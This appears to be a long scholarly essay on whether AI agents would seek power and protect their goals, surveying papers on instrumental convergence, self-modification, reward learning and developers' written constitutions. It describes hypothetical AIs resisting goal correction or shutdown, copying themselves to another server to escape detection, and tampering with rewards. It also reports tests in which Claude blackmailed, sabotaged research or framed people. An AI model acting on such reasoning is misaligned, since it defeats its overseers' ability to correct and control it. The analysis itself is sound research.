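Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support Bostrom's conclusion. The natural account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires something to compare the action with. We can't always compare it with doing nothing. Suppose a job applicant will get the job unless he contacts the committee again. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

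Sharadin therefore prefers to say that an action promotes a goal compared with a particular alternative action. In his example, Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. That comparison gives us no reason to fear Brett unless he has nothing else to eat.

Sharadin argues that for many goals, acquiring an extreme amount of resources is no better than acquiring a moderate amount. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would do better without the million. An extreme amount would help with almost any goal more than none at all, but an AI would rarely have to choose between those two, so the comparison with a moderate amount matters more for whether AI is dangerous.

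These examples show that the claim isn't true of every goal, but the gum example also depends on what counts as success. Being rich could help the buyer if the shop had run out, because she could send people to search every other shop in town. She has no time to get rich first if she wants gum in the next five minutes. But she might have a reason to if she has no deadline and doesn't care how much effort it takes, like Bostrom's AI that can never be sure it has made enough paperclips.

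For an open-ended goal, such as calculating digits of pi, Sharadin accepts that more resources may be more useful to have. He denies that trying to get them is always worthwhile, since a very ambitious attempt is harder and can fail in worse ways. Suppose an AI could calculate 1,000 trillion digits with extreme resources and 100 trillion with moderate ones, and none if its attempt to get them fails. If the ambitious attempt has a 0.05 chance of success and the modest one has a 0.90 chance, the expected numbers of digits, in trillions, are:

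ambitious attempt: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

modest attempt: 0.90 × 100 = 90

The AI should make the modest attempt. If the ambitious one had a 0.10 chance of success, it would score 100, and the AI should choose it instead.

Some philosophers say that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. On this account, gaining another dollar doesn't promote the goal of buying gum. But hiring a boat wouldn't promote the goal of counting the sand on Boracay either, because it doesn't get any sand counted. An account that leaves out such an ordinary means isn't a good test of Bostrom's thesis. Sharadin notes that its defenders usually combine it with an account based on probability, so they still have to say what an action should be compared with.

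### When power can't be ranked

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a limited version of the thesis. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or to change how likely they are. If one position offers every option that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival usually fits this description, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a dead one can do. So does free information, since the agent can ignore it.

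Most real choices involve giving up some options to get others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can tell us, in every case, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. We can turn his proof into a story about an office that is going to pick one of four restaurants by lot. An employee may either strike one restaurant off the list or give one of them three tickets in the draw while the others have one each. Striking one off leaves each of the others with a 1/3 chance. The extra tickets give the chosen restaurant a 1/2 chance and the others 1/6 each. If she gets a utility of 1 from a restaurant she likes and 0 from any other, her expected utility is:

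| Her tastes | Strike one off | Extra tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three, dislikes one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one, dislikes three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't say which choice gives her more power without knowing how fussy she is. But if she could choose the restaurant herself, she would do at least as well as with either of the other options, whatever her tastes. Tarsney calls the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty "absolute power", and shows that no agent that maximises expected utility would do better in any other position. Being very close to absolute power is nearly as good.

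An AI with a good chance of such power might therefore be willing to take large risks for it. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI and failure 0. If it expects a utility of 0.3 without trying, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 30 per cent, but if it expects 0.95, it should try only when its chance is above 95 per cent. Tarsney thinks we could infer relatively little from the thesis about AIs in a world of many powerful rivals, where none could hope for anything like absolute power.

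Gaining power in this sense doesn't always mean that someone else loses it. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way, one of them could gain power only if another lost some.

### Faults or features?

Willem Fourie (2025), in *Instrumental Goals in Advanced AI Systems*, argues that an AI's instrumental goals, such as seeking power, may result from how it is made, even if its designers never intended them. He draws on Aristotle's distinction between what a thing does because of what it is and what happens by accident. A wooden bed burns because it is made of wood, although the carpenter didn't intend it to. Fourie concludes that people should focus more on understanding and managing these goals than on eliminating them, whereas researchers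 usually treat them as failures to prevent.

This seems sensible for tendencies that any useful agent needs, such as gathering information before it acts, but less convincing for power-seeking. A wooden bed can burn whatever people use it for, but how much power an AI seeks depends on its goal and its options. Engineers may be able to change both, so they don't have to accept power-seeking merely because it isn't a malfunction.

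### When nobody knows the goal

Suppose some engineers find a very capable AI on a server and have no idea what it wants. If it plans well and cares about outcomes, they can expect it to use information that bears on its decisions, keep its options open, and accept an offer of near-absolute power, provided each has no drawback or risk. Even these predictions could fail if the AI disliked power in itself.

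The engineers can't tell whether the AI would rather have money or a faster computer, or whether it would risk discovery by copying itself to another server. It would have little reason to copy itself if it could finish its task by Friday where it is, but it might have a strong reason if it wanted to calculate pi forever. Its decision would also depend on how likely the copy was to survive and what the engineers would do if they caught it. If it expected them to switch it off that evening anyway, it would have less to lose by trying.

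## Must an agent protect its own goal?

The engineers who found the AI on their server might try to give it a new goal. Omohundro and Bostrom both thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably resist. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps that goal, because it will go on working towards it. So the agent has an instrumental reason to keep its goal, whatever the goal is.

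Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi. Suppose somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows that he would kill people if he took it, and he doesn't want anyone to die, so he refuses. The murderer he would have become might be happy with the change, but that gives Gandhi no reason to take it.

The argument applies only to terminal goals, since a sensible agent drops an instrumental goal as soon as it stops being useful. It also doesn't require the agent to care about its own survival. Bostrom suggests that keeping the same goal could matter more than survival to a program that can easily copy itself or move to another machine. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and makes 10 a day should welcome being replaced by an AI that has the same goal and can make 15, but it should object to being replaced by one that would bake cakes.

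*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a stronger version of the argument, in which an agent that cares only about maximising a certain utility function will never choose an action it predicts would alter that function. "Never" is too strong, because an agent can sometimes get more of what it wants by changing its goal.

### Marian and the blue wall

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that dropping the goal is instrumentally irrational. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Giving up a worthwhile goal might be a failure of ends-rationality. But Bostrom's thesis covers agents with goals as odd as counting sand, so its defenders can appeal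 only to means-rationality.

In one example from Southan and colleagues, slightly simplified here, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will no longer want to paint the wall on the second. She knows this and doesn't press it. On the first day she paints half the wall, as her goal requires. On the second she leaves the rest white, but by then she doesn't want it blue. There seems to be no time at which she has a goal and fails to take the means to it. Southan and colleagues call this the timing problem.

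A critic of the paper replied that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses the button, so pressing it is a necessary means, just like the paint. If she had poured the second day's paint down the drain, we would say she went wrong when she poured it away, not when she found the tin empty the next morning.

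Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures that it will lack the means it needs later. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to achieve it while still having it. By the time Marian has failed to paint the wall blue, she no longer wants it blue.

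This answer isn't convincing, because an agent can neglect the means to a goal that it won't have when the failure comes. Suppose a woman wants her niece to inherit her house and knows that her son will get it unless she signs a will, but she never signs one. When her son inherits the house, she is dead and wants nothing, but she failed to take the means to her goal while she was alive. Southan and colleagues could say that their exception doesn't cover her, because the means she neglected was a signature and not the goal itself. But their reason for the exception, that the agent doesn't have the goal at the time of the failure, applies to her as well as to Marian.

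They have a better case if Marian simply changes her mind. The instrumental principle lets an agent give up an end instead of taking the means to it. If Marian stops wanting a blue wall the moment she notices the button, she never has the goal while refusing to do what it requires. But if she decides at noon to let the goal lapse at midnight, then for twelve hours she intends to have a blue wall and refuses to do what she believes is necessary to get it.

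The principle is about how an agent's attitudes fit together at one time, so it doesn't require an agent to keep an end over time. That requirement would need a separate principle about sticking to one's intentions. Bratman has argued that people should usually stick to their plans unless something relevant changes, partly because people who keep reconsidering get less done. This is good advice for someone with many projects, but it is less clear how it would apply to an AI that wanted only to count sand, because the AI would have no other goals to pursue if it dropped that one.

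Bostrom's thesis is mainly about what agents would do, and we can often predict that someone won't do something even if no rule of rationality forbids it. Gandhi would refuse the pill whether or not taking it would be irrational. But if Southan and colleagues are even partly right, knowing that an AI is good at choosing means isn't enough to predict that it will keep its goal. We also need to know how it evaluates a future in which it wants something else.

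### Four ways to count two days' work

Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day and will run for two days. At the end of the first day it can keep its goal or switch to another. If it switches to cakes, it will bake 10 on the second day. If it switches to toothpicks, which are much easier to make, it will produce 50. Each item counts for one point if the agent values it at all. Whether the agent should switch depends on how it adds up the points.

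| How the agent scores the two days | Keep paperclips | Switch to cakes | Switch to toothpicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| By its present goal, but looking only one day ahead | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| By its present goal, but expecting to make paperclips whatever it does | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Each day by the goal it has that day | 20 | 20 | 60 |

An agent has a reason to keep its present goal only if it scores both days by that goal and foresees what it would do after switching. If it looks only one day ahead, or doesn't realise that switching would change its behaviour, it has no reason either way. An agent that scores each day by that day's goal has no reason to prefer paperclips to cakes, but it has a strong reason to prefer toothpicks. It would score even higher with a goal it could achieve by doing nothing.

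The agent has a reason to keep its goal even if it cares less about the second day than the first. If it multiplies the second day's points by a discount factor γ, keeping its goal beats switching to cakes by 10γ points, which is above zero whenever γ is. But it may not be willing to do much to protect the goal. Suppose a fault has a 0.2 chance of switching its goal to cakes overnight, and repairing it on the first day would take time in which the agent could make 3 paperclips. If the agent doesn't discount, it expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 paperclips to the fault, so it should leave the fault alone. If it were going to run for thirty days, it would expect to lose 0.2 × 290 = 58, and it should make the repair.

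### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved more general results of this kind. In their model, an agent does something in the world at each step and also chooses the utility function it will use next, or the policy by which it will choose its actions. They compare three kinds of agent:

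- A realistic agent predicts how it would behave after a change and judges the result by its present utility function.
- An ignorant agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if changing itself would have no effect on how it behaves.
- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by whatever utility function it will have then.

If u₁ is the utility function the agent starts with, u₂ the one it has on the second day and so on, the realistic and hedonistic agents add up the future roughly as follows:

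realistic: u₁(day 1) + γ · u₁(day 2) + γ² · u₁(day 3) + …

hedonistic: u₁(day 1) + γ · u₂(day 2) + γ² · u₃(day 3) + …

Utilities in the model run from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that gives 1 to everything. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent then expects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest possible total. An ignorant agent expects the same score whether or not it changes itself, so it might damage its own circuits. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy for its original utility function will change itself only into agents that also act optimally by that function, at least in the situations it actually reaches.

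One example in the paper is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent would type the command. Afterwards it might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not mind being shut down. A realistic agent wouldn't type the command, because it would see that its altered self would have no reason to play good moves and would win fewer games. It might still tamper with the chess program to get rewards for games it hadn't won, because that would change what it observes and not its utility function.

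*Model-based Utility Functions* had already shown that at least one of the best policies for an agent leaves the agent as it is. This guarantee is weak because another policy might score just as well and still change the agent, and because the result holds even for ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues show that *every* best policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to it. The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster, for example, so its designers don't have to penalise all self-modification.

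The theorem can't show whether an actual AI would be realistic in this sense. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, since they define a realistic agent as one that maximises that function. They also assume that the agent knows which of its actions would change its utility function. A robot trying to keep its goal could still type a command that rewrote it, if it didn't know what the command did.

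Protecting a goal is also dangerous if the designers got the goal wrong. Suppose they wrote "paperclips" when they meant "staples". Letting them correct the mistake at the end of the first day would mean 10 fewer paperclips, which is a loss by the AI's present goal. Everitt and colleagues say that a realistic agent would resist such a correction. This seems a reasonable inference, but their theorem doesn't cover it, because in their model only the agent can change its utility function.

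Agents that are still learning raise similar problems. If programmers plan to update an AI's utility function as it learns what people value, a realistic AI would want to stop the updates, since each would move it away from its present goal. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* avoids this because its goal of doing what its owner wants stays fixed, and only its beliefs about what she wants change. Programmers also often make an AI take occasional random actions so that it can correct mistaken beliefs about the world. These actions usually lower its expected utility, so a realistic AI might remove the instruction to take them.

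### When changing a goal serves the goal

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal may have a reason to change that goal. Bostrom's first example is a bargain. Suppose an AI wants only paperclips and has enough scrap to make 20. A supplier could lend it enough steel for 100 more, if it later returned enough for 30. But once the AI had the steel, it would rather make paperclips than repay the loan. The supplier can see this by inspecting the AI's program, so he refuses. If the AI first gives itself a second terminal goal of keeping its promises, and makes it strong enough to outweigh 30 paperclips, the supplier will lend it the steel. The AI will then end up with 20 + 100 − 30 = 90 paperclips instead of 20, so adding the second goal serves the original one.

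A threat can have the same effect. Suppose a rival can also read the AI's program, and will wreck its machinery tonight unless it comes to value cakes as much as paperclips. If the AI refuses, it will have only the 10 paperclips it made today. If it gives in, it will spend tomorrow making 5 paperclips and 5 cakes, and end up with 15 paperclips. But the rival might not have made the threat if he had known the AI couldn't change its goal. An AI would therefore have a reason to make its goal unchangeable in advance if it expected such threats, and a reason to keep it changeable if it expected good bargains.

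These cases don't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that an agent's observations can't depend on how it has modified itself. That assumption rules out suppliers and rivals who can read the agent's program and respond to what they find.

Bostrom also points out that storing part of a complicated goal can use more resources than that part is worth. Suppose an AI's goal includes a rule about paperclips on Mars, and the AI could use the memory that stores the rule to make 5 more paperclips. If the rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever mattering, and would then be worth 1,000 paperclips, keeping it is worth only 1 paperclip on average, so the AI should delete it. This could be dangerous if the AI misjudged the odds. An AI that wanted to make paperclips without hurting anyone might delete the part about not hurting anyone because it wrongly expected never to be in a position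 to do so.

An agent can also have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become more compassionate. Bostrom's example is a person who decides to have a child. She may not care much for children now, but she expects to love her own for its own sake. This is a little like taking Gandhi's pill, since she knows it will change what she ultimately wants. But Gandhi, judging by his present values, condemns the person he would become, whereas she may already want to be someone who loves a child, or want a life as a parent that includes this change.

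### Wanting something whether or not one still wants it

Parfit noticed that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A man who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if he still feels like swimming then. If he stops wanting to swim before the moon rises, he loses nothing by staying out of the water, so he has no reason to protect the desire. Gandhi, by contrast, wants people to stay alive even if he stops caring about them, which is why he refuses the pill that would make him want to kill.

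Goal preservation follows from a terminal goal only if the agent judges the future by its present goal, including any future in which it no longer has that goal. The agent must also foresee how a change of goal would affect its behaviour, and nobody must be offering it enough to make the change worthwhile. Neither the instrumental principle nor the phrase "make paperclips" implies that the agent judges the future this way. An AI might want there to be paperclips whatever it later comes to want, or it might want them only as long as it still wants them.

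Both AIs have paperclips as their terminal goal, because the second also makes them for their own sake. The two could run identical workshops for years, and the engineers might discover the difference only when they tried to change an AI's goal. Experiments in which language models seem to protect their goals are evidence about which kind of AI people have built.

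## Where do the goals of trained AI systems come from?

Yudkowsky could write the goal of his penicillin system in one line: 1 if the sister lives, 0 if she dies. Nobody writes such a line for a language model, the kind of AI behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces in response to other text. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve some score, and at the end none of them is labeled as a goal. The developers choose the training material and the score, and hope that training produces a model with suitable goals.

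### From predicting text to doing a job

Training begins with an enormous collection of text. The model reads part of a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Suppose the passage is "she put the keys in her", the next word is "pocket", and the model gave "pocket" a probability of 0.2. Its penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. With a probability of 0.8, the penalty would have been about 0.2. The computer shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, then repeats the process with the next word. A model that predicts well can continue a saint's letters or a swindler's, so prediction alone doesn't give it a single set of goals, though it does learn a great deal about what people want and how they try to get it.

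Developers then train the model on sample conversations in which an assistant behaves as they would like. The model still predicts text, but now mostly the words of one character, the assistant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction about AI often does. If so, some of the model's good behaviour depended on it playing the character of Claude.

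Next comes reinforcement learning. The model produces answers of its own, and a person or a program gives each one a number, the reward. In the simplest method, the computer then changes the weights by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(answer)

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, R is the reward, and α is a small number that sets the size of each step. ∇ log π(answer) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. A reward of 2 moves them twice as far as a reward of 1, and a negative reward makes the answer less likely. The reward is a term in the developers' equation and may never appear in the model's input. When training ends, the developers can stop calculating rewards, and the model will keep answering as before.

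Users' instructions come last and don't normally change the model's weights. A request to fix a bug adds text to the model's input. Whether the model fixes the bug depends on how training shaped its response to requests.

### The reward, the learned goal and the task

Suppose developers train a coding model by giving it a reward of 1 whenever its corrected program passes a set of tests. A user later asks it to fix a bug. The model itself may have come to pursue programs that work, tests that pass, or the approval of whoever is checking. Or it may just have a bundle of habits that don't amount to a goal. If it never had a chance to cheat in training, all of these would have earned the same reward, so the reward can't have selected one over the others. They lead to different behavior when the model discovers that it could edit the tests.

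Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this gap in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches for weights that score well, and they pointed out that it might find a program that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. They called such a program a mesa-optimiser. Its goal could differ from the score used to select it, just as natural selection favoured whoever left the most descendants but produced people who care about many other things.

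In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner argued against the common assumption that an agent trained with rewards will want reward. His main point, which the equation above shows, is that reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded answer, and this need not have included any thought of reward. Ring and Orseau's agent with the delusion box wants reward because they defined it that way, and training might not produce an agent like it. But Turner's argument doesn't rule one out. If a model learned how its answers were scored, and thinking about the scorer helped it score well, training would strengthen that thinking too.

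An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, also published in 2022, gave a clear example of an AI learning a different goal from the intended one. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran skilfully past it to the end. Developers of much larger systems expect similar problems. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company's models don't yet behave entirely as it intends, partly because a model can produce the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons".

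### Vegetables or ice cream

No test can show whether advice is kind or a story is good, so developers often base rewards on people's choices. They ask people to choose between two examples of behaviour and train a program to work out what reward would explain the choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how this method can go badly wrong even when people choose sensibly.

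In their opening example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice looks the same whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and is eating them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

Marklund and colleagues distinguish the reward of a state, r, which measures how good it is in itself, from its value, V\*, which, as in Bellman's equation, also counts what it can lead to. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they naturally consider where each clip is heading. The probability that Alice picks clip 1 over clip 2 is then

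σ([r(clip 1) + V\*(end of clip 1)] − [r(clip 2) + V\*(end of clip 2)])

where σ is a function that turns a difference into a probability, giving 0.5 when the difference is zero and nearly 1 when it is large. But the usual learning method assumes that her choices follow

σ(r̂(clip 1) − r̂(clip 2))

and looks for the reward function r̂ that fits them best. It has no term for where a clip is heading, so r̂ has to absorb it. Suppose both clips last one step and start in the same place. Alice's choice depends only on the values of the two endings, and the method explains it by their rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data of this kind linking all the states, r̂ will equal V\* apart from a constant. The method has learned that everything useful is good in itself. With longer clips it learns a mixture of reward and value.

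### Alice at the airport

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show that giving an AI some reward for useful steps can be disastrous, even though we might expect the AI to do the job the way a person would. We can picture the example as an AI that plans Alice's holidays.

Each day Alice is at home, at the airport or on the beach. A day at home is worth 0 to her, a day at the airport −1 and a day on the beach 101. She can reach the beach only through the airport, and after one day there she has to go home. On any day at home, the AI has only a 1 in 98 chance of getting her to the airport. Once she is there, it can send her on to the beach or keep her waiting for as long as it likes. If it always moves her on, she spends an average of 98 days at home for each day at the airport and each day on the beach. Her average reward is

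(98 × 0 − 1 + 101) / 100 = 1

The AI can't do better than this. The worst it can do is leave her at the airport for good, which gives her −1 a day.

We set the value of home at 0. To find the value of each other state, we add up how far each day's reward is above or below that average of 1, until she is home again. The beach has a value of 101 − 1 = 100. The airport has a value of 100 − 2 = 98, because its reward of −1 is 2 below the average and the beach comes next. The airport's value is nearly as high as the beach's, although nobody would choose the airport for its own sake.

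Now let the learned reward be a mixture,

r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V\*

where β is the degree to which it confuses the two. The AI picks whichever plan has the higher average.

| Reward the AI uses | Home | Airport | Beach | Daily average with holidays | Daily average if she never leaves the airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own (β = 0) | 0 | −1 | 101 | 1 | −1 |
| β = 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | 100.99 | 1.01 | −0.01 |
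| β = 0.05 | 0 | 3.95 | 100.95 | 1.05 | 3.95 |
| β = 1 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 1.98 | 98 |

Once β passes about 0.02, the AI keeps Alice at the airport forever. With a β of 0.05, it still rates the beach about 25 times as highly as the airport, but she can be at the airport every day and on the beach only one day in a hundred. A better holiday would make the AI more prone to this mistake, because it would also raise the value of the airport. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, the AI will choose the worst possible plan if the final reward is large enough and the chance of setting out is small enough.

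The example goes wrong because the best state is hard to revisit and a useful but unpleasant one is easy to stay in. In a 2018 study of Atari games, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward function learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, and finishing the level ended the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who might wash their hands for hours. Treatment usually starts by asking a patient to hold off for a minute and builds up to longer periods. An AI rewarded for each short success could keep asking for one-minute pauses, since a cured patient would leave and bring it no more reward.

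Their most surprising case is shutdown. Bostrom expected AIs with almost any goal to resist being switched off. In this case, people want the AI to shut itself down, but the learned reward also favours the steps that lead to shutdown. The AI might then never shut down, so that it can keep taking those steps.

This problem also arises when designers set rewards for progress by hand. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program for steering a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal. A year later Andrew Ng and colleagues proposed rewarding progress but subtracting the same amount for going back. If Alice's AI got a bonus equal to the change in value at each step, it would get 98 for taking her to the airport, 2 for the beach and −100 for bringing her home, for a total of zero. Keeping her at the airport would earn no bonus either, so the AI would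 have no reason to do it. This works when designers know which part of the reward is a bonus for progress, but a reward function learned from Alice's choices mixes that bonus with the rest of the reward.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem about slight confusion covers only their three-state example, and they say their definition is probably too strict for real cases. The length of the AI's task also matters. If developers score each of a chatbot's answers once, the chatbot can't accumulate reward by staying partway through the task, though it might still learn to sound careful rather than to be right. The therapist, who sees the same patient for months, is a closer match.

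Alice concludes that she should go to the airport because she wants to be on the beach. An AI that plans with the learned reward has the goal of reaching the airport without the reasoning behind it, so it treats her conclusion as a premise. It has no reason to give up that goal when it stops being useful, whereas the shopper stopped wanting her car keys when she heard about the chocolate.

### Telling a model why

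Developers also try to supply the missing reasons by explaining in words what they want and why. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude was a list of standalone principles. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution*, which explains much more, because the company had come to think that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways. The new document favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and explains the rules it does contain. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself".

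A rule that a model could construct for itself is a conclusion, at least if the model relies on the reasons for it. Relying on the reasons helps with cases that the rule's authors didn't foresee. A new shop assistant who knows only that she must never prop open the back door may leave a ground-floor window open all night. If she knows the rule is there to keep out thieves, she will shut the window too. But she may also prop open the door when she is sure there are no thieves about, and she may be wrong. Anthropic accepts that specific rules sometimes have advantages, such as making a model more predictable.

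Developers could test whether reasons help by training one model on bare rules and another on the same rules with explanations. Kutasov and colleagues compared something slightly different: examples of good behaviour with and without the reasoning behind it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22 per cent of the time on average.

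They then trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. For another version, they generated the responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, then removed those instructions before training. The assistant still always acted well, but it explained itself more often. Training on these responses brought the rate down to about 3 per cent, and using nearly three times as much text brought it down to about 1 per cent.

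In a third set of training data, the user rather than the AI faced a dilemma, and the assistant gave advice in line with the constitution. About 3 million tokens of this data (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Most of the improvement came from having Claude reread each draft response alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

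They also tried teaching the constitution directly, by training a model on documents about it and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

These are large effects, and the advice result is the most impressive because the training looked so unlike the test. But they come from Anthropic's own tests of its own models, and the comparison may not isolate the effect of the explanations. Responses that include explanations may also be better written or more thoughtful in other ways, and the model may have learned from that. The researchers had also switched off the model's private reasoning, so the "reasoning" was part of the reply to the user. A model could learn both to explain well and to behave well without its behaviour depending on the explanations. Kutasov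 and colleagues recognise a similar risk with the constitution, which a model might learn to recite without internalising it.

### Rules that don't depend on being persuaded

Neither company relies on persuasion for the most serious matters. Anthropic lists some things that Claude should never do and explains why, because it wants Claude to understand the reasons and "ideally agree". The word "ideally" implies that Claude might not agree, and the prohibitions presumably apply even then.

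OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a document that ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come OpenAI's other instructions, then those of the developer who built the product, then those of the user, and finally defaults about matters such as style. OpenAI (2025) tells the model not to reinterpret a higher rule because a lower-ranking message contains a command, a clever argument or a claim that thousands of people will die. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

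It can be sensible to hold to a rule against an argument one can't answer. Suppose that breaking a rule would do 1 unit of good if the argument for breaking it is sound, and 1,000 units of harm if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that the argument is sound, breaking the rule is worthwhile only when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 1,000

which means that *p* must be above 0.999. A model that talks to millions of people, some of whom are trying to trick it, can hardly ever be so sure. If the possible harm were only 2, a probability above two-thirds would do, and the model would lose more by refusing to listen. This is a good reason to keep such rules for catastrophes and let argument settle the rest.

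A recovering alcoholic may reason in the same way about his rule of never drinking. He knows why he made it, but he doesn't reconsider it at parties, where he is most likely to find a good argument for one glass. There he treats the rule as a premise, although he first reached it as a conclusion.

The reasoning behind a trained model's goals may have been done by its developer. OpenAI hopes to benefit humanity, and the first edition of its Model Spec (2024) included that among the assistant's own objectives. OpenAI now describes it as the company's goal and not one that models should pursue autonomously. It wants models to follow its ranking of instructions even when some people disagree with the result, partly because it doesn't want to be the judge of what is good for society. It also argues that intelligence alone can't settle such trade-offs, which is close to Bostrom's view. OpenAI therefore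 uses the ranking as a means to its own goal but intends the model to treat it as something like an end.

The same thing happened to Alice's airport, except that OpenAI does it on purpose. The danger is smaller with prohibitions, because an AI that builds no bombs can't obey a ban on building them any better, whereas it can always collect more reward by keeping Alice at the airport for another day.

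OpenAI's "No other objectives" rule allows the assistant to pursue only goals that follow from the instructions that apply to it. The assistant must never treat preserving itself, evading shutdown, or gathering computing power or money as "ends in themselves", though it may consider them where they are strictly instrumental to following instructions. OpenAI added the rule in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

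The rule alone wouldn't reassure Bostrom, because the AIs he describes seek resources only as a means to other goals. OpenAI deals with this separately, by requiring the assistant and the user to agree on what the assistant may do. In one example, a user wants to book a business trip to London, and before starting, the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours to make the bookings. Every agreement must include a time after which the assistant stops, and the assistant may not acquire resources or modify itself unless its instructions explicitly authorise this.

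If a model worked exactly as OpenAI intends, it would derive the goal of booking a trip from two premises: that it should follow the instructions that apply to it, and that the user has asked for the trip. If the user cancelled, the second premise would no longer hold and the model would drop the goal. But the Model Spec describes what OpenAI wants, mainly for human readers, and the model doesn't run it as a program. A model that books trips perfectly might be following instructions, or it might have learned to pursue completed bookings for their own sake. One way to find out would be to cancel halfway through and see whether the model stops.

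## Do present AI systems behave as if they had terminal goals?

Suppose the user cancels her trip to London halfway through the task, and the model still reserves a hotel. It may want completed bookings for their own sake, or it may want to follow her instructions and have missed the cancellation. Either a bad goal or a planning mistake could explain the reservation, so the reservation alone doesn't show what the model wants.

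### One action, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how serious this problem is. They describe an agent by its goal, R, and its planner, p, which is whatever procedure turns the goal into behaviour. If π is what the agent does in every situation, a goal and a planner fit the agent whenever

p(R) = π

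For any goal, some planner satisfies this equation. The brother who gives his sister penicillin presumably wants her to live, but other explanations fit his behavior equally well.

| What he wants | How he chooses | Giving | Withholding | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His sister to live | Highest expected utility | 0.9 | 0.3 | Gives it |
| His sister to die | Lowest expected utility | 0.1 | 0.7 | Gives it |
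| Nothing | Gives penicillin out of habit | – | – | Gives it |

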